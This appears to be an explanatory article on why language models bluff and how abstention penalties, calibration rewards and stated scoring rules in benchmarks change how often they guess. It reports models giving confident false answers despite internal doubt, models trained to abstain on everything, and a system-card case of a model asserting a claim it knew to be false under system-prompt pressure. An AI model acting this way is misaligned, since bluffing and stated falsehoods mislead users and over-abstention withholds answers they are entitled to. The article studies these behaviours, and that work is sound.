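Some of the 135 cases may not be bluffs. A model can identify a gap, reread the question and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the gap doesn't matter. Its answer would then match its reasoning. For many of the questions, the grader was told to look for either a number or a statement that information was missing, so it could have counted a reply as unsupported even if the reply openly assumed a price before giving a total. Counting the replies that disclosed their assumptions would help separate these cases from bluffs.

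The effect of the two-sentence instruction also suggests that the model detects gaps in its knowledge but doesn't act on them. A model that assumed every question needs an answer would respond to permission to abstain in much this way. But a model that had learned to please the user might too, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right. The person who asked gets a made-up price either way, but the distinction matters to developers because a model that detects a gap and ignores it needs different training from one that never detects it.

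It is unclear how much of this applies to a question about an obscure person's birth year, which has no missing premise. Li and Gu expect their method to fail on factual errors that the model makes without internal signs of uncertainty. They also found that training longer on a single example made the model wrongly abstain more often on hard science questions, where a lack of knowledge resembles a missing premise.

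For facts about people, the closest known signal of internal doubt is one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to unfamiliar names. If a name activates this signal and the model still gives a birth year without hedging, it is fair to call the answer a bluff. If the name is familiar but the model never learned the year, there may be no internal doubt to hide, and a false year is an error rather than a bluff.

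### What readers believe

Readers see only the text of a model's reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that text conveys the model's uncertainty. Participants read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

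People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their judgments were also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers. This supports the view that guesses mislead readers when they aren't marked as guesses. Readers adjusted their trust when the wording gave them reason to, but the default explanations contained too little information about the model's confidence.

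The remedy depends on the model's internal confidence still indicating how likely its answer is to be right. In the birth-year example, wording based on the trained model's 87% agreement would be something like "I'm fairly sure it was A". Since A is right only half the time, a reader who believed that would be more misled than one given only the year.

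## Rewards and tests that make admitting uncertainty worthwhile

A right-or-wrong reward gives "unknown" and a false year the same score. The simplest repair is to make the false year cost something.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error earns −λ, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the developer chooses. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

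p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering is better when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. In the birth-year example, take again the questions on which year A is right half the time:

| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Average score for "A" | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.5 | A |
| 0.5 | 33% | +0.25 | A |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | Either |
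| 3 | 75% | −1 | "unknown" |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | "unknown" |

The penalty for wrong answers also changes each reply's push in a training step. With λ = 3, years A, B and C earn about −1, −1.7 and −2.3 on these questions, and the model's average reward is −0.87. "Unknown" earns 0, which is now above average, so it gets a push of +0.35, while all three years get negative pushes. With the same fairly strong KL penalty that earlier left A with 87% of the probability, "unknown" would end up with more than 99.9%.

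Giving partial credit for abstentions has the same effect as penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, a model scores better on average by answering when its probability of being correct is above t. A model that gets 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore has the same incentive as one that gets no credit for it and loses 3 points for an error.

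### Training with a penalty of 1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty of 1. They used GRPO and questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested the models on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they trained versions that got the same low reward for an abstention as for an error. These are the average results in percent when the models had no documents to consult:

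| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, abstention scored as an error | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, abstention scored as an error | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Compared with the version that scored abstentions as errors, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 6 points and its rate of wrong answers by 43 points. Qwen's accuracy fell by 10 points and its rate of wrong answers by 58. When the trained Llama did answer, it was right 60% of the time, up from 37%.

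Wei and colleagues define truthfulness as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0. Without documents, every other method they tried, including R-Tuning and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, averaged below 0 on both models.

The training taught the models to abstain selectively. As it went on, the share of abstentions rose in groups of samples that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one right answer. On school mathematics, which this training did not cover, the trained Llama kept its accuracy (84.6%, compared with 83.0% before) and abstained on only 2.7% of the problems, while the R-Tuning version abstained on 91%.

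The threshold didn't carry over to every kind of question, though. Without documents, the trained Llama answered 8% of MuSiQue's multi-step questions correctly and 16% incorrectly. When it answered, it was right only about a third of the time, but with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above half.

### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate version of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on hard competition mathematics, with a prompt that offered "I don't know" as a reply. They then drew 16 samples for each of 2,538 other problems:

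| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by about 5 points and right answers by less than one point. Abstaining on the same number of problems at random would have reduced right answers by about 5 points and wrong answers by less than one, so the model must have had some idea of which answers were doubtful.

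Raising the penalty further reduced wrong answers much less. Between 1 and 5, the threshold rose from 50% to 83%, but wrong answers fell by only one point. The model probably made many of the remaining errors with high confidence, and a penalty can't remove those without also making the model abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly. This happened when the penalty rose from 5 to 10. Right answers fell by 19 points and wrong ones by 2.5, so the model lost between seven and eight right answers for each error it avoided. That was a good trade under the reward, because at λ = 10 an error cancels ten right answers, but it would probably be a bad one for someone checking homework.

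The researchers used the same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the figures may be slightly flattering.

The separation was cleaner on logic puzzles, where Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 10% of the simpler puzzles and 60% of the complex ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%.

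### When models abstain too much

A penalty can also go wrong, as it did on the same puzzles at λ = 20, where the model learned to abstain on everything. At λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but that figure was back to about 10% by step 300.

A plausible explanation is that a model makes many mistakes early in training, so abstaining is its best policy at first, and answering earns more reward than abstaining only once the model has improved. It can then learn to answer more often only if it still samples some answers. If it abstains every time, every reward is 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. The Llama model that had stopped abstaining had the opposite problem, since it couldn't learn to abstain again.

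How far a model goes in this direction depends on what it knows. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. An error always cost 1, and they varied the reward for an abstention:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
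| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on everything once the threshold passes its overall accuracy. Granite's accuracy is below the 50% threshold, so its sudden jump in abstentions there looks more like a response to the reward than a malfunction. With no reward for abstaining, Granite gave 15% right answers and 6% wrong ones, and scored better than it would have by answering everything. But a user would get an answer to only about one question in five. The test had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

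In Jha and colleagues' experiments on open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never replied "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no abstentions to reward, and the abstention rate stayed at 0%. They then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. Because the replacements were random, they taught the model that it could abstain but not when it should. After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. But it answered only 35% correctly, compared with 66% for the version without fine-tuning, while its wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%.

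### Along the trade-off or beyond it

If training only makes a model more cautious, the model becomes safer but gives fewer useful answers. To improve on this tradeoff, it has to get better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tested this on three models that developers had tuned to abstain. Its benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern things that the game's wiki documented only after the models' reference material ended. One is how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The item exists and people know the answer, so these questions resemble a question about an obscure birth year more than problems with a missing premise do.

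Given five retrieved wiki passages, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version tuned to abstain, did so on 89.3% but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The other two tuned models, Trust-Align 7B and *Abstain-R1*, also abstained more and answered less than the models they were tuned from. Thakur and colleagues drew a frontier through other models' best combinations of abstaining and answering. All three tuned models lay on or near this frontier, and none was clearly beyond it.

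This is a serious but not decisive objection to claims that such training teaches models the limits of their knowledge. All three models are small, and the comparison didn't include the models from Wei and colleagues or Mohamadi and colleagues. Abstain-R1, whose reward discourages abstaining on answerable questions, was also never meant to handle facts the model hasn't learned. The mathematics results suggest that a modest penalty can do better than general caution, but they come from problems much like the training problems, whereas the Minecraft questions were new to the tuned models.

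### Who chooses the penalty

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

Wei and colleagues concluded that abstentions should be neither rewarded nor penalized. They compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for an abstention, on questions with documents available, and the version trained with 0 had the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the version trained with 0. If an abstention counts as 0.5 instead, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 comes out ahead, 51.6 to 49.2.

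Developers could train several models with different penalties and use them in turn. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the λ = 10 model first, and whenever a model abstained, they passed the problem to the model with the next lower penalty. The full chain got 90.0% right and needed an average of only 1.58 attempts per problem, but 10.0% of its answers were wrong because the last model always guesses. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

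A single model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient than separate models. The same team trained one by varying the stated penalty from problem to problem. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Another solution is to let the model answer and say how sure it is, so that the reader can decide what to do with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). After reasoning about a question, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

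c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, any gap between q and p lowers the reward, so the model should report its true probability, q = p. It then earns p² on average, which is highest for its most probable answer.

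In the birth-year example, "A, 50%" earns 0.25 on average. Claiming 90% confidence would cut that to 0.09, and claiming 100% would cut it to 0. The other years earn less even with honest confidence, 0.11 for "B, 33%" and 0.03 for "C, 17%". The model therefore does best by answering A and admitting that it is only 50% sure.

The reward needs the correctness term. If it were only the negative squared error, "A, 50%" would earn −0.25, and the model could earn a perfect 0 by naming a year certain to be wrong with 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. Under one common rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, "A, 50%" would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the wrong answer with 0% confidence would still score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works with scoring rules that have bounded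 penalties, such as the Brier score.

RLCR still trains the model to guess rather than say "unknown", but the model also states its confidence in each guess. An abstention can't be right, so it gets a reward of at most 0. Any answer with some chance of being right gets more on average, if the model states its confidence accurately. An application can then hide answers below a chosen confidence level, so λ can be chosen when the model is used rather than when it is trained.

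Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. Calibration error here compares accuracy with stated confidence rather than with agreement between samples:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
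|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A large difference on HotpotQA was expected, because only the RLCR model had been trained to state its confidence. A fairer comparison is with a separate model trained to judge the right-or-wrong model's answers. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, only slightly worse than RLCR's, but this approach requires running two models. In a second experiment, on mathematics, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10.

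The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the right-or-wrong model that instruction lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error only to 0.09 and made its replies less than half as long.

In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from the researchers' university, Puri says of ordinary reinforcement learning, "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." The article also reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That figure matches the result on HotpotQA, the dataset the model trained on. On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21, which is about half that of the model rewarded only for correctness but still large. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model also gave contradictory answers confidences that added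 up to more than 100%.

These errors matter most when wrong answers are heavily penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their own RLCR model on the mathematics problems and, for a penalty of λ, had it answer only when its stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). At penalties of 0 and 1, it did about as well as the models they had trained for those penalties. At a penalty of 10, it answered 42.7% of the problems correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, while the model trained for that penalty answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% incorrectly. Many of the RLCR model's correct answers had a stated confidence below the 91% threshold, and some of its wrong answers were above it. Training for a known penalty worked better in that case, but a single RLCR model can be used for any penalty.

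### Several answers in one reply

RLCR still produces a single year. A family historian might prefer a reply such as "A 50%, B 33%, C 17%", which would show much of the base model's answer distribution without repeated sampling. Puri, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write replies like this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026).

The model gives three different answers, each with a confidence. Its reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences must also add up to no more than 100%. Listing year B with the model's true confidence of 33% lowers the reward by only about 0.04 if B is wrong and raises it by about 0.85 if B is right.

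The researchers compared this with drawing three separate samples from an RLCR model trained to give one answer. On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, the separate samples often repeated one another. Training a model to give several answers raised the score for correct diagnoses from 0.65 to 0.77 and cut the total length from 1,378 tokens to 510. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.27. The one-answer model scored only 0.49 when asked for three diagnoses, so the training was necessary.

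A reader who looks only at the first answer in the list may get a wrong answer more often. On the medical questions, the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model that gave one answer. On HotpotQA, however, the first answer was right slightly more often than before (19% compared with 17%). The part of the reward that counts right answers doesn't depend on their order, which may explain why the best diagnosis didn't always come first.

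### Tests that punish abstention

A model trained to admit uncertainty may drop in accuracy rankings. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2%.

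Most prominent tests share this bias. Of the ten the team took from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its graders score real conversations out of 10. Their instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, a category that may include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains some false claims.

Adding a test for hallucinations would change little if developers still chose models by their scores on the main tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question of the existing tests, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

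They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. They wanted to know whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. This check is related to grouping many samples by meaning but takes less computation.

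Each cell gives the score without the check and then with it. With no penalty, the score is the accuracy, and with a penalty of 1, it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

| Model | Hidden rule, no penalty | Hidden rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, no penalty | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
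| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule was hidden, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and Grok 4's from about 47% to 15%. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check improved every score when the rule was stated.

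The results are not fully comparable because, when the stated rule had no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. That version of the check could hardly lower accuracy, and raised it by only one or two points. The result still supports the proposal in one respect, since a system can switch between guessing and abstaining only if it has been told which one the test rewards.

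### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Stated rules help only if models adjust to them. Without the consistency check, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on all 4,326 questions.

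Older models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On 1,273 medical questions, none of the models abstained at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The penalties had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100.

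One reply from DeepSeek-V3 shows how a stated penalty can fail to prevent a guess. The question was about two people's salaries and didn't make clear whether both had risen by the same percentage. The reply mentioned this ambiguity and the 5-point penalty, and described "I don't know" as the safest response. It then continued "But if forced to choose", although the prompt didn't require a choice, and gave a wrong figure.

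Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that responded perfectly to stated penalties might bluff in ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be. A test could hide its penalties and set them according to the harm each error would do, which would show whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. The test's designers would have to decide, for example, how much worse a wrong elevator limit is than a wrong birth year.

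## How often current models guess when they do not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs a factual test that scores a wrong answer lower than no answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test to measure both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The current version, v1.1, came out in October 2026 and has 3,000 open questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer each question once, without search or other tools, and another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

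For v1.1 the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original 6,000 questions, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Three measures of the same replies

Besides accuracy, Artificial Analysis reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstentions and partial answers count as zero. The third measure is

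hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

which leaves out every question the model got right.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard in early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort came first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage of correct replies minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of the model's replies were wrong. The other 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of its non-correct replies that were wrong, was therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

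Fable 5.2 gave a false answer to 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and it abstained or answered in part on the rest. Only about one in eight of all its replies was false, and when it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time. Reasoning effort made little difference, since the scores at the next two settings imply false-answer rates of 59% and 57% on missed questions.

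Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The rankings also limit how accurate it can have been. Fable 5.2 held the top three places on net score, with 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. A model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h has a net score of

a − h × (1 − a)

With h at 4%, a net score of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%, so Carbon's accuracy was at most about that. The table compares Fable 5.2 with Carbon at this upper limit and with a model that never answers:

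| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort), upper limit | 65% | 1% | 34% | 64 | 4% |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Carbon's true accuracy may be well below 65%. But even if it had answered nothing correctly, a 4% rate would mean it gave false answers to only about 4% of the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share.

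### Why the rankings differ

When the original version of the test came out in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus the highest net score, and Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). All but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Accuracy doesn't measure how often a model guesses when it can't answer, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure how often it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with about 1.7 billion weights, judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 8%. Suppose a model like this answered only 5% of the questions correctly. It would answer 8% of the remaining 95% incorrectly, which is 7.6% of all the questions, so most of its answers would be false despite its low hallucination rate.

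Very limited knowledge can also make it easier for a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can reply "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5% of the questions, all ones it now abstains on, and nothing else changed. It would give more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%). Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index, in which this test's accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The improvement would therefore lower the model's index score by about 0.4 points.

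The net score doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of λ for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12λ, and Carbon, at its upper limit, about 65 − 1.4λ. Carbon would lead if the penalty were above about 1.3, or above 2.9 if its accuracy were only 50%. Someone looking for leads to check might therefore prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who will act on the answers without checking them might prefer Carbon.

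### Similar accuracy, different amounts of guessing

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA, show how much abstention can vary between models of similar accuracy. The table gives the figures from the announcement of their 2025 preprint, which differ somewhat from those they published in 2026. Its last two columns apply the AA-Omniscience formulas:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
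|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning version) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |

GPT-5-mini must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It abstained on about half the questions and still got 22% right. If o4-mini had abstained on a random half, its right answers would have dropped from 24% to about 12%. GPT-5-mini probably didn't know much more than o4-mini, since the two scored about the same when a prompt told them to guess. Even so, GPT-5-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones, and would have had a better net score by abstaining on everything.

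Google's models changed in a similar way within a few months. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 55% accuracy and a net score of 33. Wrong answers fell from about 40% of all replies to 22%, while right answers hardly changed. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. Greater knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the newer model answered no more questions correctly. The scores are compatible with changes to the training examples, the rewards or something else.

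### Removing the right option

A model that abstains often may be cautious about everything rather than aware of what it doesn't know. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, using 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question had the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct response. Eight models answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

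The last column below gives the approximate accuracy of the answers when the right option was present, leaving out abstentions. It follows from the rates that the study reports:

| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
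| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |

Abstention rates on the answerable version ranged from 0% to 63%, with OpenAI models at both extremes. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra.

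Those small increases understate the effect somewhat, because removing the right option should matter mainly on questions where the model would have picked it. Astra picked it in about 34% of its replies when it was available. If its behaviour on the other questions stayed the same, its 11-point increase means it switched to abstaining on about a third of the questions it would have answered correctly and picked a false answer on the rest. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 switched to abstaining on about a quarter of such questions, and Sol on about 3%.

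One possible reason is that a model can find the right option by comparing it with the others. When that option is missing, the same comparison leads the model to the false answer that looks most plausible. A model that picks the right option may therefore be unable to produce the answer without the list.

Wilcox and colleagues call it "false abstention" when a model abstains although the right option is present. That label is too harsh if the model doesn't know the finding, since abstaining is reasonable when it would otherwise have to guess. The questions concern particular places, seasons and populations, so a model may not know the answer. About 92% of Astra's answers were right, which makes its abstentions look less like a fault. But it gave far fewer right answers than Sol, which picked the right option about 57% of the time.

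Offering an abstention option may have raised some of these rates, as the "Unknown" option did in Ling and colleagues' logic experiments. Language models wrote and checked the Arctic questions, and no expert reviewed a sample, so some answers marked as right may be wrong.

### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two products that share weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, before v1.1 of the benchmark existed. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

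The two effects nearly cancelled out. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 (57 on the leaderboard's scale), slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. A penalty above 1 for each wrong answer would have given Mythos 5 a clearer lead. So a newer model can know more, or at least answer more questions correctly, without becoming more reliable by this measure.

Anthropic's other honesty results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. In automated behavioural tests, it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, when a system prompt called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, although its written reasoning identified the claim as false and judged the request "low-harm".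 Such false statements aren't guesses, so a better sense of what the model knows wouldn't prevent them.

In OpenAI's testing, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% (The Next Web, 2026). AA-Omniscience uses a different measure, so this figure doesn't show that Astra matches Gemini 4 Carbon. The drop is consistent with the Arctic results, in which Astra abstained far more often than OpenAI's 5.6 models.

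The system card does little to explain such changes. It lists broad kinds of training data and describes the goal of post-training as making the model an assistant that fits the values in Anthropic's constitution. It doesn't give the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training summary for the next version, released in November.

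### Why the rates can't isolate reinforcement learning

Jackson and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during post-training. The experiments with right-or-wrong rewards make this plausible, but comparing released models can't test it. Fable 5.2 and Carbon come from different companies and differ in their pretraining text, example replies and probably many other parts of their training. The companies' written guidance on when to express doubt may also play a part. A higher hallucination rate could come from any of these, or from a prompt that doesn't make clear that abstaining is acceptable. On SimpleQA, simply stating the scoring rule changed how often models abstained.

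A product can involve more than one model. Fable 5.2's leaderboard entry ran with its "default fallback", which in Fable 5.1 was a less capable Claude model that took over when a safety filter blocked a request. If Fable 5.2 works the same way, another model may have written a few of its answers.

To isolate the effect of a reward, an experiment must change only the reward, as Wei and colleagues did. Developers could run such experiments on their large models, but outsiders would need access to the training.

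Some wrong answers in these tests are not guesses. AA-Omniscience grades a false date copied from many websites the same as one picked at random, and none of its four grades records whether the reply expressed doubt. Each model answers each question only once, so the results also don't show whether it would give the same answer again.
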